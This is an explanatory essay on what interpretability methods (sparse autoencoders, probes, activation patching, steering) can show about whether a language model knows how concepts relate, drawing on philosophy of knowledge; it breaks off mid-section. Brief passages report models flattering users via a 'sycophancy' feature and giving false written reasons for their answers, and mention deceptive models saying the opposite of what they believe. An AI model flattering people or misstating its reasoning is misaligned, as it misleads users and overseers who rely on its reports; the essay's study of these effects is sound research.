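# What interpretability findings show about a model's knowledge of how concepts relate

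## What are features and relations, and how do researchers look inside a model?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network learns from examples through many small adjustments to its internal numbers, and nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of these numbers, and reading them directly doesn't explain how the model works. Mechanistic interpretability is the most ambitious part of the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes it as reverse engineering a network's computations into algorithms and concepts that a person can understand.

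Researchers often match something inside a model to a concept. For example, they may find one pattern of activity that appears when a text mentions dogs and another that appears when a text mentions animals. Saying that the model knows that dogs are animals goes slightly further than saying that it knows about dogs and animals. Whether the further claim is justified depends on what such patterns are and on what it means to know how two concepts are related.

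### From text to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives out a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the score, the likelier the model makes that token as the next one. Everything in between happens to lists of numbers. The model starts by looking up a list for each token, the token's embedding, and then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

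y = x + attention(x)

z = y + feedforward(y)

Here x stands for the lists as they enter the layer and z for the lists as they leave it. The attention block moves information between tokens, so the list at "it" can pick up information from "dog" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's list separately. Every block takes its input from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. After the last layer, the stream at the last token determines the scores for the next token.

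Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and they stay the same for every text. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each text, such as the contents of the residual stream. Most interpretability methods examine or change activations rather than weights.

### Concepts as directions

A feature is a direction or other unit in a model's activations that responds to a recognisable property of the input. Real models use thousands of numbers per token, but this example uses three. Suppose that the activation at the last word of a text about a dog is (3, 4, 1), and that at the last word of a text about a car it is (4, −3, 2). The first number is high in both, so it can't distinguish dogs from cars on its own. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) can. To measure how far an activation points in that direction, researchers multiply the matching entries and add the results. The dog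 text gives 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 + 0×1 = 5, and the car text gives 0.6×4 − 0.8×3 + 0×2 = 0. If, over many texts, the values were high wherever dogs came up and near zero elsewhere, researchers would call this direction a dog feature.

Researchers describe features as directions rather than single entries, or neurons, because a neuron often responds to unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In three dimensions, only three directions can be perpendicular to one another, so any further direction must overlap with at least one of them. For example, if the animal feature is (0, 0.6, 0.8), an activation of (3, 4, 0), which points purely along the dog direction, also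 gives a reading of 2.4 for "animal" because the two directions are not perpendicular. With thousands of dimensions, this interference shrinks, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A model can tolerate the interference that remains as long as any one text involves only a few of the features.

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis with good support and some known exceptions. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures.

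Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use "feature" to mean the thing inside the model and sometimes the thing in the world that it stands for. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. In this report, "feature" always means the vehicle. A feature's content could be an object, a property, a relation or an entire proposition, and a researcher's label is a guess about which. A feature labelled "capital" might respond to particular cities, to the property of being a capital, or to the relation between a city and its country.

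### Tools for finding and testing features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts in advance. It is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. From an activation x it computes a much longer list a, with one entry per candidate feature, and from a it rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original:

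a = σ(xE + b), x̂ = aD + c

The SAE learns the numbers in E, D, b and c, and σ is a simple function, typically one that turns negative values into zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total size of the entries in a, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each row of D is a direction in the model's activation space, and these rows are the dictionary. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation has numbers. It can be far bigger, and *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2025), describes an SAE for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million entries, of which about 100 are active at a time. A person or another language model then looks at the texts on which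 an entry is most active and proposes a label.

A probe is a classifier or regression trained on a model's activations to predict a property of the input that the researcher has chosen in advance. For example, a researcher might collect activations from thousands of texts, label each text by whether its last word names an animal, and train the probe to predict the label from the activation. The probe is often just a weighted sum, like the dog reading above. If it succeeds on new texts, the property is decodable, meaning that it can be recovered from the activations. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken probes to thermometers. The comparison fits because a thermometer measures a room's temperature without showing whether anything in the room depends on it, and a probe likewise doesn't show whether the model uses the property. Some newer methods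 don't require a fixed list of properties. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) groups them as verbalisation methods, which decode activations into ordinary language, in several cases using a second model trained to do so.

Activation patching intervenes in a model's computation by replacing some of its activations on one input with those from another, so that researchers can observe the effect on the output. In the standard procedure that Bereska and Gavves describe, applied here to capitals, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The capital of Italy is", to which it answers "Rome". Finally, the researcher runs the Italian prompt again, but inserts the saved French activation at one chosen layer and token. If the answer changes to "Paris", the activation at that place carried enough information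 to switch the answer. Inserting the Italian activation into the French run instead tests whether the answer "Paris" requires the activation normally at that place. In a related technique, ablation, researchers replace the activation with zeros or an average.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations to change the output, giving x + αv, where x is the activation, v the direction and α the strength. In the three-number example, adding five times the dog direction to the car activation (4, −3, 2) gives (7, 1, 2), and the dog reading rises from 0 to 5. The researcher then checks whether the model starts writing about dogs. The direction can come from an SAE's dictionary, or from subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another.

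A circuit is a set of connected components inside a model that together carry out a computation. The best-known example predicts how repeated text continues. In Sawant and Krejčí's illustration, "Aunt Sally" appears early in a text and "Aunt" appears again later. One component in an attention block records, at each token, which token came before it. A component in a later layer uses that record to find the token that followed the earlier "Aunt", and copies "Sally" as the prediction. To find a circuit, researchers disable or patch connections between components and keep those that matter for the behaviour. They then test the circuit by running the model with only those connections intact. Zhang and colleagues call the circuit faithful if this preserves the output.

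### What a relation is

In mathematics, a relation is a set of ordered pairs. The relation "is the capital of" contains (Paris, France) and (Tokyo, Japan), and "is a kind of" contains (dog, animal) and (oak, tree). Each pair is an instance of the relation, and its two members are the subject and the object. Because the pairs are ordered, "is a kind of" does not contain (animal, dog).

Every relation has an inverse, formed by swapping the members of every pair. The inverse of "is the capital of" is "has as its capital". A relation is symmetric if swapping the members of any of its pairs gives a pair that is also in the relation. "Borders" is symmetric, since France borders Spain and Spain borders France, but neither of the running examples is. A relation is transitive if, whenever it links x to y and y to z, it also links x to z. "Is a kind of" is transitive, so if dogs are mammals and mammals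 are animals, then dogs are animals. "Is the capital of" has no pairs to link up in this way, because Paris is the capital of France but France is not the capital of anything.

The two relations also differ in how many correct answers they allow, which affects experiments. Almost every country has one capital, so "The capital of France is" has one right continuation. "A dog is a kind of" has many, including "mammal", "pet" and "animal". If a model continues with "pet", that isn't evidence for or against it knowing that a dog is an animal.

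### Three things that "the model knows the relation" can mean

When people say that a model knows a relation, they may mean little more than that it contains the relation's instances, or they may mean much more. A printed list of capitals contains every instance of "is the capital of", but no one would say that the list knows anything.

People who say a model knows a relation may mean that it knows some instances of the relation. For example, it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and also gives the right capitals for Japan and Peru. It could do this with a separate learned response for each country, with nothing in common between them.

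They may mean that the model uses a single general state or mechanism for every country, whether France, Japan or Peru. This claim implies more than that the model answers correctly. If such a state or mechanism exists, damaging it should spoil the answers for all the countries, whereas damaging a separate response for France should leave the answer for Japan intact.

Or they may mean that the model can use the relation's formal properties to reason. If such a model is told that a whippet is a kind of dog, it concludes that a whippet is a kind of animal. If it has learned that Paris is the capital of France, it can also answer the question "What is the capital of France?"

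A model can have some of these abilities without the others. It could name the capitals of two hundred countries using two hundred separate responses, with no general mechanism behind them. A single mechanism for finding any country's capital would be general, but it might not identify a country from its capital. A model might also reason faultlessly about invented kinds of creature while knowing very few real ones. Philosophers set further conditions for knowledge, so even if a model passed every behavioural test here, whether it has knowledge would still be open to dispute.

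### Stored relations and relations in the prompt

A model can get an instance of a relation from training, which stores it in the weights, or from the user's prompt. Chalmers connects this with an older distinction in the philosophy of mind between standing dispositions and active states. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is a standing disposition because they hold it even when asleep, and in a neural network the weights would encode it. A judgment that someone is making now is an active state, and its counterpart in a network is in the activations.

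If the prompt says that Greg lives in Italy, the weights contain nothing about this Greg, and the model has the fact only while the prompt is in its context. Finding a relation in the activations does not show whether it came from the prompt or from training, because a fact stored in the weights must also affect the activations to influence the answer. Experimenters separate the two by using invented names, so that a correct answer has to come from the prompt, or by asking about a real capital that the prompt does not mention, so that it has to come from training. Success at one task is weak evidence about the other, since a model can repeat a pairing from the prompt with a circuit as simple as the one for "Aunt Sally".

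The prompt case also shows most plainly why a list of active concepts doesn't capture how they are related. "Greg lives in Italy and Mia lives in Japan" and "Greg lives in Japan and Mia lives in Italy" involve the same people and countries. Features for the two names and the two countries could be equally active in both, so something else has to record who lives in which country. Chalmers similarly points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". He therefore distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, from propositional interpretability, which identifies what the system takes to be true or aims to bring about. Williams and colleagues consider it an open question how models build representations of whole facts from representations of their parts.

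Suppose researchers have found one feature for "dog" and another for "animal", and both labels are correct. The sentence "Dogs are animals" may activate both features, but so may "animals are dogs" and "no dogs are animals". Does finding these features show that the model knows dogs are animals, and if so, in which of the senses above?

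## What does it take to know a relation?

Finding features for "dog" and "animal" could be strong evidence that a model knows dogs are animals, or hardly any, depending on what knowing a relation involves. Philosophers disagree about that, and their accounts call for different experiments. Some accounts require a particular kind of state or mechanism inside the model, while others require only the right behaviour, so features are irrelevant to them.

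### Justified true belief and reliability

On the traditional definition, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The justification requirement rules out lucky guesses. Someone who picks Canberra at random from a list of Australian cities has found the capital but doesn't know that it is the capital.

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a justified belief can be true by luck. In one such example, John sees an animal in a field, takes it for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog, but there is a sheep elsewhere in the field, where John can't see it. Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman ask instead whether the process that produced a belief generally leads to true beliefs.

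Reliability matters for relations because a shortcut can give many right answers. Suppose that a model names a country's capital by naming the city that its training texts mention most often alongside that country. It will probably be right about France, Japan and Peru, and wrong about Australia and Turkey. For a reliabilist, whether the model knows that Paris is the capital of France depends on how broadly we describe its process. Naming a country's most mentioned city often gives the wrong capital, but naming France's most mentioned city always gives the right one. Critics of reliabilism call this the generality problem, because the theory doesn't specify how broadly to describe a process. Interpretability can at least narrow the options by showing which mechanism produces "Paris" and which other questions use the same mechanism. Researchers could then measure how often that mechanism is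 right, especially for countries like Australia, where the most mentioned city isn't the capital.

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that a language model could meet or fail. They started from the observation that researchers often say a model knows a fact once it fills in one blank correctly. But a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and still answer "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called".

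One of the five definitions drops justification altogether and makes belief more demanding. A model believes a statement p in this stronger sense if:

- it has high confidence in p compared with the alternatives
- it also believes everything that follows from p
- it believes nothing that implies that p is false.

The second condition involves relations directly, since under it a model couldn't believe that dogs are animals without also believing that whatever isn't an animal isn't a dog. But no one could fully meet this condition. A person who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem. A looser definition, which Fierro and colleagues take from J. L. Austin, covers only the relevant consequences and allows some failures.

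Fierro and colleagues tested the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed with the statement and said that platypuses have fur. But it also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. They concluded that the model fails the strict definition and passes the looser one. The failure is not clear-cut, because people say "mammals don't lay eggs" as a generalisation with exceptions, like "birds fly", and someone who knows all about platypuses might give the same four answers. A better question would be whether *every* mammal gives birth to live young. The team offered the example only to illustrate the method, and tested just one or two consequences.

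To apply the justified-true-belief definition, they asked the model to explain its answer step by step. It listed the features that platypuses share with other mammals, and they accepted this as a justification because the steps were correct. But a model's written explanation may have little to do with how it reached the answer. Chalmers cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models often gave false reasons for their answers. Stronger evidence would causally connect the justification to the answer, for example by tracing the answer to training texts that state the fact, or by showing that the model recalled it rather than guessed. One study that Fierro and colleagues describe excluded facts that a model got right even without the crucial part of the question.

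Fierro and colleagues link that study to another of the five definitions, on which knowledge is true belief that comes from intellectual virtue. This means that the believer arrives at the truth because they were aiming at it. In their survey of 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, this was the most popular definition among the philosophers. It was accepted by 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists. The two groups differed more on whether language models at the time knew anything. Among philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, compared with 31% and 34% of computer scientists. It is hard to say what aiming at the truth would mean for a language model, and Fierro and colleagues leave open how to test for it.

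### Tacit knowledge

All these definitions deal with one fact at a time. An accurate model could satisfy them whether it has a separate response for every country or one general mechanism for capitals.

Gareth Evans's "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981) separates the two possibilities with a toy language of ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. If *a* stands for John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald. Any name can go with any predicate, so the language has 100 sentences.

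Two speakers could both understand all 100 sentences formed from ten names and ten predicates, but know them in different ways. One has learned each sentence separately, as if from a phrase book. The other has learned 20 rules, one for each name and each predicate, plus a rule for combining them. Both would pass an ordinary comprehension test, but they would differ in what they lost if part of their knowledge were damaged. Losing one item would leave the phrase-book speaker unable to understand one sentence, while losing the rule for *a* would leave the rule speaker unable to understand all ten sentences about John, with the other 90 unaffected. They would also differ in how they learned an eleventh name. Once the rule speaker found out whom it stood for, they would immediately understand ten new sentences, which the phrase-book speaker would have to learn one by one.

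Martin Davies turned this idea into a general account of tacit knowledge, which Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies to language models. Tacit knowledge of a rule falls between having the rule explicitly and merely conforming to it. A system has a rule explicitly if the rule is written down somewhere in it and the system looks the rule up. Conforming only requires behaviour that matches the rule, so a system can conform to several rules at once. In Budding's example, a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs, and its answers might fit a rule about pointy and floppy ears equally well as a rule about slitted and round pupils. The philosopher W. V. Quine had used the same point against the whole idea of tacit rules, asking how anyone could tell which of the many rules that fit a speaker's behaviour was guiding it.

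Davies's answer is to set three conditions. Budding explains them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks with either "Paris" or "Berlin".

The first condition is semantic description, which means the inputs and outputs must stand for something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do. The internal states between them don't need a meaning that a person can read, so a feature that nobody can label could still be part of tacit knowledge.

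Causal systematicity is the main condition. It requires that when several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one internal state or mechanism, which Davies calls a "causal common factor", is responsible for all of them. For example, a network should use the same internal state to complete both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris". A network that had memorised each sentence would produce the same answers by separate routes. This gives Davies a reply to Quine, because an intervention can distinguish the two networks even when their answers are identical. Changing a common factor changes the answers to all the Eiffel Tower sentences, while changing one memorised route changes only one answer.

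The remaining condition, syntactic structure, requires inputs with the same meaning to share some physical property that sends them to the common factor. "Syntactic" does not refer to grammar here. In the landmark network, for instance, one pattern of activity might appear at the input whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower, and never otherwise.

Davies thought that connectionist networks, the predecessors of today's neural networks, failed this condition. They spread each word over many units, and the pattern for a word could vary with its context, so "coffee" in "drinking coffee" might have a different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no property, nothing guarantees that the network will process them the same way. Without that guarantee, Davies saw no grounds for attributing tacit knowledge to the network.

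Budding replies that he asked for too much. She proposes that inputs with similar meanings only need to be close together in the model's space of activations, which the embedding layer of a transformer achieves. She cites experiments in which researchers edited one fact in a model and found that its answers to reworded questions usually changed too, as evidence that closeness leads to shared processing.

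For repeated words, a transformer may not need the weaker condition, because a token's initial embedding is the same in every text. Budding does need closeness for paraphrases with no words in common, but closeness doesn't establish much by itself. "Paris" and "Rome" are also close together, and a model that treated all nearby inputs alike would mix up their countries. The model must also process paraphrases of one fact together and different facts separately, so Budding's argument depends mostly on causal systematicity. She calls the evidence for that preliminary. The edits she relies on sometimes failed to carry over to paraphrases or affected unrelated facts, and another team found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well.

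Her case also concerns individual facts. If a single state underlies every wording of "Paris is the capital of France", the model tacitly knows that fact, but we cannot infer anything from this about Japan or Peru. Davies's definition is relative to a pattern, so a model can be systematic about each capital separately without being systematic about capitals in general.

Facts about countries also differ from Evans's sentences in that a model has to learn each one separately. The rules for *a* and *F* are enough to work out what *Fa* means, but other facts about France and about capitals in general are not enough to work out that its capital is Paris. The model could still retrieve every capital in the same way, if its representation of each country included the capital and one mechanism could extract the capital from any of these representations. To show that the model has tacit knowledge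 of the relation itself, researchers would have to find a component like this mechanism, whose removal makes the model get many countries' capitals wrong but leaves it able to name their currencies and languages.

### Recombining the parts

Some philosophers object to calling any of this knowledge, and Evans denied that tacit knowledge was a kind of belief. A rat that once fell ill after eating a certain food uses that information only to avoid the food, whereas a person who believes the food is poisonous can also use that belief to warn a friend or murder an enemy.

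In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans proposed a condition on thought that fits this difference, the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for any other property *G* they can conceive of, and that *b* is *F*, for any other *b* they can think about. He made an exception for combinations that don't make sense. So if someone can think that Paris is the capital of France, and can think about Lyon and Spain, they must be able to think that Lyon is the capital of France and that Paris is the capital of Spain, even if they believe neither.

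Correct answers about capitals are no evidence that a model meets this condition, because the condition is partly about false thoughts and correct answers are all true. Researchers could instead ask the model to suppose that Lyon is the capital of France and then say where the foreign embassies would be. They could also check whether the same internal states for "France" and "is the capital of" occur when the model processes "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France". If the model had only a single unstructured state for the whole fact about Paris, that state would have no parts to reuse in the sentence about Lyon.

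Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar observation in 1988 and used it to argue against connectionism. People who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity and explained it by saying that the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts. They argued that a connectionist network could have a unit that stands for John's loving Mary and no unit for Mary's loving John. Someone could train a network to have both, but nothing in its design would explain why the two abilities always occur together in people. They thought a network that did combine parts according to rules would just implement the symbolic system they favoured.

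Current language models easily handle both sentences about John and Mary. That doesn't settle the argument, because Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking why the two abilities occur together, and a model could have learned each from different training texts. Opponents also questioned the choice Fodor and Pylyshyn offered. *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate*, a dissertation on the dispute, argues that connectionist models can do kinds of processing that symbolic models can't, and that the absence of explicit rules doesn't distinguish them from symbolic models.

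Their argument suggests that interpretability researchers should look for the parts. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues on prompts that say who lives where. They used separate probes to find the names and the countries, and another to find which name goes with which country. The activations for a name and its country have matching values in one small part of the activation space, which the researchers call a binding subspace. This suggests that a model can represent "Greg lives in Italy" using parts that it also uses for other people and places. For a relation like "loves", where order matters, researchers would also have to find what marks the lover and the loved, and show that switching these markers reverses who loves whom.

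### Does having a concept involve knowing its relations?

Inferentialists hold that a concept consists at least partly of its relations to other concepts. On their view, most interpretability research is mistaken to treat the concept of a dog and the fact that dogs are animals as separate things to look for. Wilfrid Sellars argued that nobody could have the concept of green without having many other concepts too. Robert Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. A person who says that something is red is committed to its being coloured and not green. The parrot may be as accurate as any person, but it draws no such conclusions, so Brandom holds that it doesn't have the concept of red.

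A feature that is active whenever a text mentions dogs has so far been shown to do only what a parrot can be trained to do, which is to respond reliably to something. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, who write about understanding rather than knowledge, still count such features as a first level of understanding. An inferentialist would not call the feature a "concept of a dog" until researchers had shown that its activity makes the model more likely to conclude that something is an animal and less likely to conclude that it is a cat.

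Fodor took the opposite view. According to his atomism, a concept is about dogs because dogs lawfully cause it to be active, and someone could in principle have it without having the concept of an animal or any other concept. His main argument is that inferentialists can't say which relations matter. If all of them do, two people who disagree about anything to do with dogs have different concepts, and it is unclear how they can disagree about the same thing. If only some do, there has to be a principled way to choose them, and Fodor, following Quine, thought there was none. Even "cats are animals" is open to doubt. Hilary Putnam imagined discovering that cats had always been robots controlled from Mars. We would then say that cats weren't animals, but we would still be talking about cats.

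Inferentialists can reply that having a concept requires making enough of the right inferences, with no sharp boundary for what counts as enough, just as there is none for being able to speak French. That seems reasonable for "dogs are animals" but helps much less with "Paris is the capital of France". Perhaps nobody has the concept of a capital without realising that capitals are usually cities and have something to do with government, but plenty of people have it without knowing the capital of Peru. Inferentialism therefore gives no reason to expect a model that has the concepts to know particular geographical facts.

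If researchers have found a feature that responds only to dogs and know nothing else about it, they still have to test its relation to animals separately, on both Fodor's view and Brandom's. Fodor could accept that the feature is a concept of dogs, but he would say that the relation to animals is a further matter. Brandom would say that it isn't yet a concept of dogs, because nobody has shown that relation.

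Chalmers says that theories of what mental states mean usually appeal either to information (what a state correlates with) or to use (what the state goes on to do), and he thinks a complete theory will probably need something from each. Information works well for perception, such as neurons that detect edges. It works less well for addition or democracy, which have no single look or sound to correlate with. Use handles those better but often leaves several interpretations open. The relation "is a kind of" is closer to addition than to an edge, so evidence about what a feature does should count for more here than evidence about which texts activate it. Other options include Nicholas Shea's theory, in which relations among internal states can themselves represent relations in the world.

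### From a concept to a belief

Believing that dogs are animals takes more than having the concepts "dog" and "animal" and being able to combine them. A person can suppose that Lyon is the capital of France, hope that it will become the capital, or give it a one per cent chance of being the capital. These are different attitudes to the same proposition, and Chalmers wants interpretability to find attitudes as well as propositions. His long-term goal is a system he calls a thought logger, which would record a model's beliefs, goals and probabilities as they occur.

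He finds SAEs poorly suited to this. Some entries in an SAE's dictionary may correspond to whole propositions, but he thinks there cannot be an entry for every proposition. Other entries may not correspond to concepts at all. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, researchers found a "sycophancy" feature that is active when the model flatters the user, but a model can flatter someone without having a concept of flattery. To find a belief about dogs, researchers would have to learn how the model combines its concepts into a proposition, and then how a proposition it accepts differs from one it is only considering.

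Chalmers allows for weaker versions of these attitudes, so that researchers don't first have to decide whether a model has a mind. In this weaker sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. But anyone who thinks knowledge requires a mind will want more than this kind of representation.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give more specific tests. They propose four standards for identifying a state that a model uses to mark statements as true or false and then relies on when producing text. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

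Accuracy means that the state should usually mark true statements as true, at least on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. But other properties can coincide with truth in the test material. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The original training sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance, when the set included negated sentences, so the probes had not detected truth in general.

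Coherence means that a state that marks a sentence as true should mark its negation as false, and should mark two sentences the same way if they describe the same situation. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples is "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". These sentences contain a relation and its inverse, so coherence already covers part of what it takes to know a relation. A model that marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true should also mark "France has Paris as its capital" as true, but not "France is the capital of Paris". But coherence isn't enough either, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be nearly as coherent as one that tracked the truth.

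Uniformity requires the same state, read in the same way, to work across different subjects. A truth direction that works for the sizes of numbers should also work for the locations of cities. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against this in current models, where the direction that separates true from false statements about cities can differ between positive and negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity mainly for practical reasons, since it lets researchers read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they don't know. A model with different truth states for different subjects would still track the truth in some sense.

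Use requires the state to affect the output as a belief would. Suppose someone asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model might recommend the newspaper instead. The expected effect of such a change is fairly easy to specify for grammar, because a plural subject needs a plural verb. For beliefs, it depends on other factors, such as whether the model is honest. An honest model and a deceptive one could both use the belief that Paris is the capital of France and say opposite things.

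Researchers have already changed their experiments in response to these criticisms. According to Williams and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark built new datasets to address the failures on negated sentences, and used interventions to test whether the states they found affected the model's answers.

Even a state that met all four standards would show only that a model believes certain statements. The model could mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true without separately representing "is the capital of", in the way that the phrase-book speaker understands *Fa*. Researchers would need Herrmann and Levinstein's tests to show that the model accepts the fact, and something more like Davies's test to show that a general mechanism for the relation underlies it.

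### Knowledge from behaviour alone

In one long philosophical tradition, none of this internal evidence is necessary. Donald Davidson argued that we work out what people believe and what they mean together, from what they say and do, by assuming that they are mostly right and consistent. Daniel Dennett described a related approach, the intentional stance, in which we treat a system as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will act sensibly given them. If this reliably predicts behaviour that would otherwise be hard to predict, then for Dennett the system has those beliefs, however it works inside. On this view, two models that respond the same way in every situation know the same things, even if one has a general mechanism and the other has an enormous list.

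In 1981, Ned Block objected by imagining a machine that stored every sensible conversation of a certain length and answered each remark by looking up a reply. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it would obviously have no intelligence. The list would be too long for such a machine to be physically possible, so someone in Dennett's position can say that anything that passes a wide enough range of tests in the real world must be doing something cleverer. This is a good reply for conversation in general, but it is weaker for capitals, because a list of about two hundred of them is easy to store.

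Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief require no internal representation, but they raise a practical objection. To find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely, an experimenter can offer a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. A language model can't spend the money and may not want it. They also argue that language models do little except produce text, so there is not much behaviour to interpret. That was a fair description of most models when they wrote, but it applies less well to systems that use tools and carry out long tasks, because their plans and mistakes give an interpreter more evidence.

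It also isn't always easy to separate behavioural evidence from internal evidence. Evans's speakers gave the same answers until one of them lost a rule, and what they could say after the damage was still behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers distinguish the two kinds of evidence too sharply, since unusual cases and patterns of error can help show which mechanism a system has. For example, if a model confuses capitals with largest cities for many countries, that suggests a shared shortcut even before anyone examines its activations.

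A study based on Dennett's approach could ignore the model's internal features and test only its behavior. Researchers would ask about capitals in many different wordings, reverse the questions, build the facts into longer problems, and give the model tasks in which a wrong capital would cause trouble, such as planning a tour of European parliaments. If they could consistently predict the model's behavior by assuming that it knows the relation, then on his view it would know the relation. Internal evidence would be useful mainly for predicting what the model will do in situations that nobody has tried.

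## Does finding a feature for each concept show that the model knows how they relate?

Finding a feature for "dog" and another for "animal" shows that a model's activations distinguish texts about dogs from other texts, and likewise texts about animals. It doesn't show that the model connects the two concepts, because that depends on what later layers do with the features. Two networks small enough to write out in full illustrate this.

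### Two networks with the same features

Suppose each network reads one word and answers a question about it, either "What kind of thing is it?" or "What sound does it make?" Layer one has a dog unit, whose value is 1 for the word "dog" and 0 for every other word, and an animal unit that does the same for the word "animal". Layer two multiplies these values by its weights and adds up a score for each possible answer. "Don't know" always scores 0.5, and the network gives the answer with the highest score.

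| Weight in layer two | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| from the dog unit to "woof" | 1 | 1 |
| from the dog unit to "animal" | 1 | 0 |
| from the animal unit to "animal" | 1 | 1 |

Both networks output the right sound for a dog, since "woof" scores 1. When asked what kind of thing a dog is, network A outputs the right answer because "animal" scores 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. In network B, "animal" scores 0×1 + 1×0 = 0, so the network outputs "don't know".

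The two networks differ only in one weight in layer two, so every word produces the same layer-one values in both. Any test that uses only those values must give the same result for both networks, whether it lists the words that activate each unit, trains a probe or an SAE on the layer, or measures the angle between the two directions. Cleaner features wouldn't help, because these are already perfect.

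Training could produce network B even if a network learns to pick out dogs only when doing so improves its answers, because the dog unit improves network B's answers to questions other than the one about kinds. In a large model trained on ordinary text, a dog feature probably has many uses, and some of them probably depend on dogs being animals. That guess is reasonable, but we base it on what we know about the training text and could have made it before anyone found the feature.

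An experimenter can tell the networks apart by setting the dog unit to 0 and asking what kind of thing a dog is. Network A's answer changes from "animal" to "don't know", while network B's stays the same. If the experimenter asks only about sounds, both answers change in the same way. So it isn't enough to show that a feature affects the output, because the experiment has to involve the relation in question.

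### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Experiments on a real feature have the same limitation. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used an SAE to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how the team tested it.

A sensitivity test checks whether the feature is active when the Golden Gate Bridge comes up in any form. The feature was active for phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", for mentions in different languages, and even for images. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, could also pass this test, so the researchers tested for specificity too. They found that the feature reached its strongest activations only when the bridge was present, which makes it much less likely that the feature represents one of those broader concepts.

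Researchers also steered the model by fixing its Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. Claude normally says it has no physical form when asked, but the steered model said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature can therefore strongly affect what the model writes, although steering it so far outside its normal range gives weaker evidence about what it does in ordinary use.

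None of these experiments tested whether the model knows that the bridge is in San Francisco. The steered answer mentioned the bridge's orange colour and suspension cables, but this isn't clear evidence that the feature leads to facts about the bridge. The answer already contained the words "Golden Gate Bridge", and the model could have continued from those words without further help from the feature. For a better test, researchers could raise the feature to an ordinary level while the model reads about an unnamed bridge, and then ask which city the bridge is in. Raising a Brooklyn Bridge feature instead should change the answer to New York. If it did, they would have evidence about two instances of the relation "is located in".

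### Does the model itself use these features?

The units in networks A and B were part of the design, but in a real model researchers have to infer the features. An SAE produces a dictionary of features whether or not the model computes with them.

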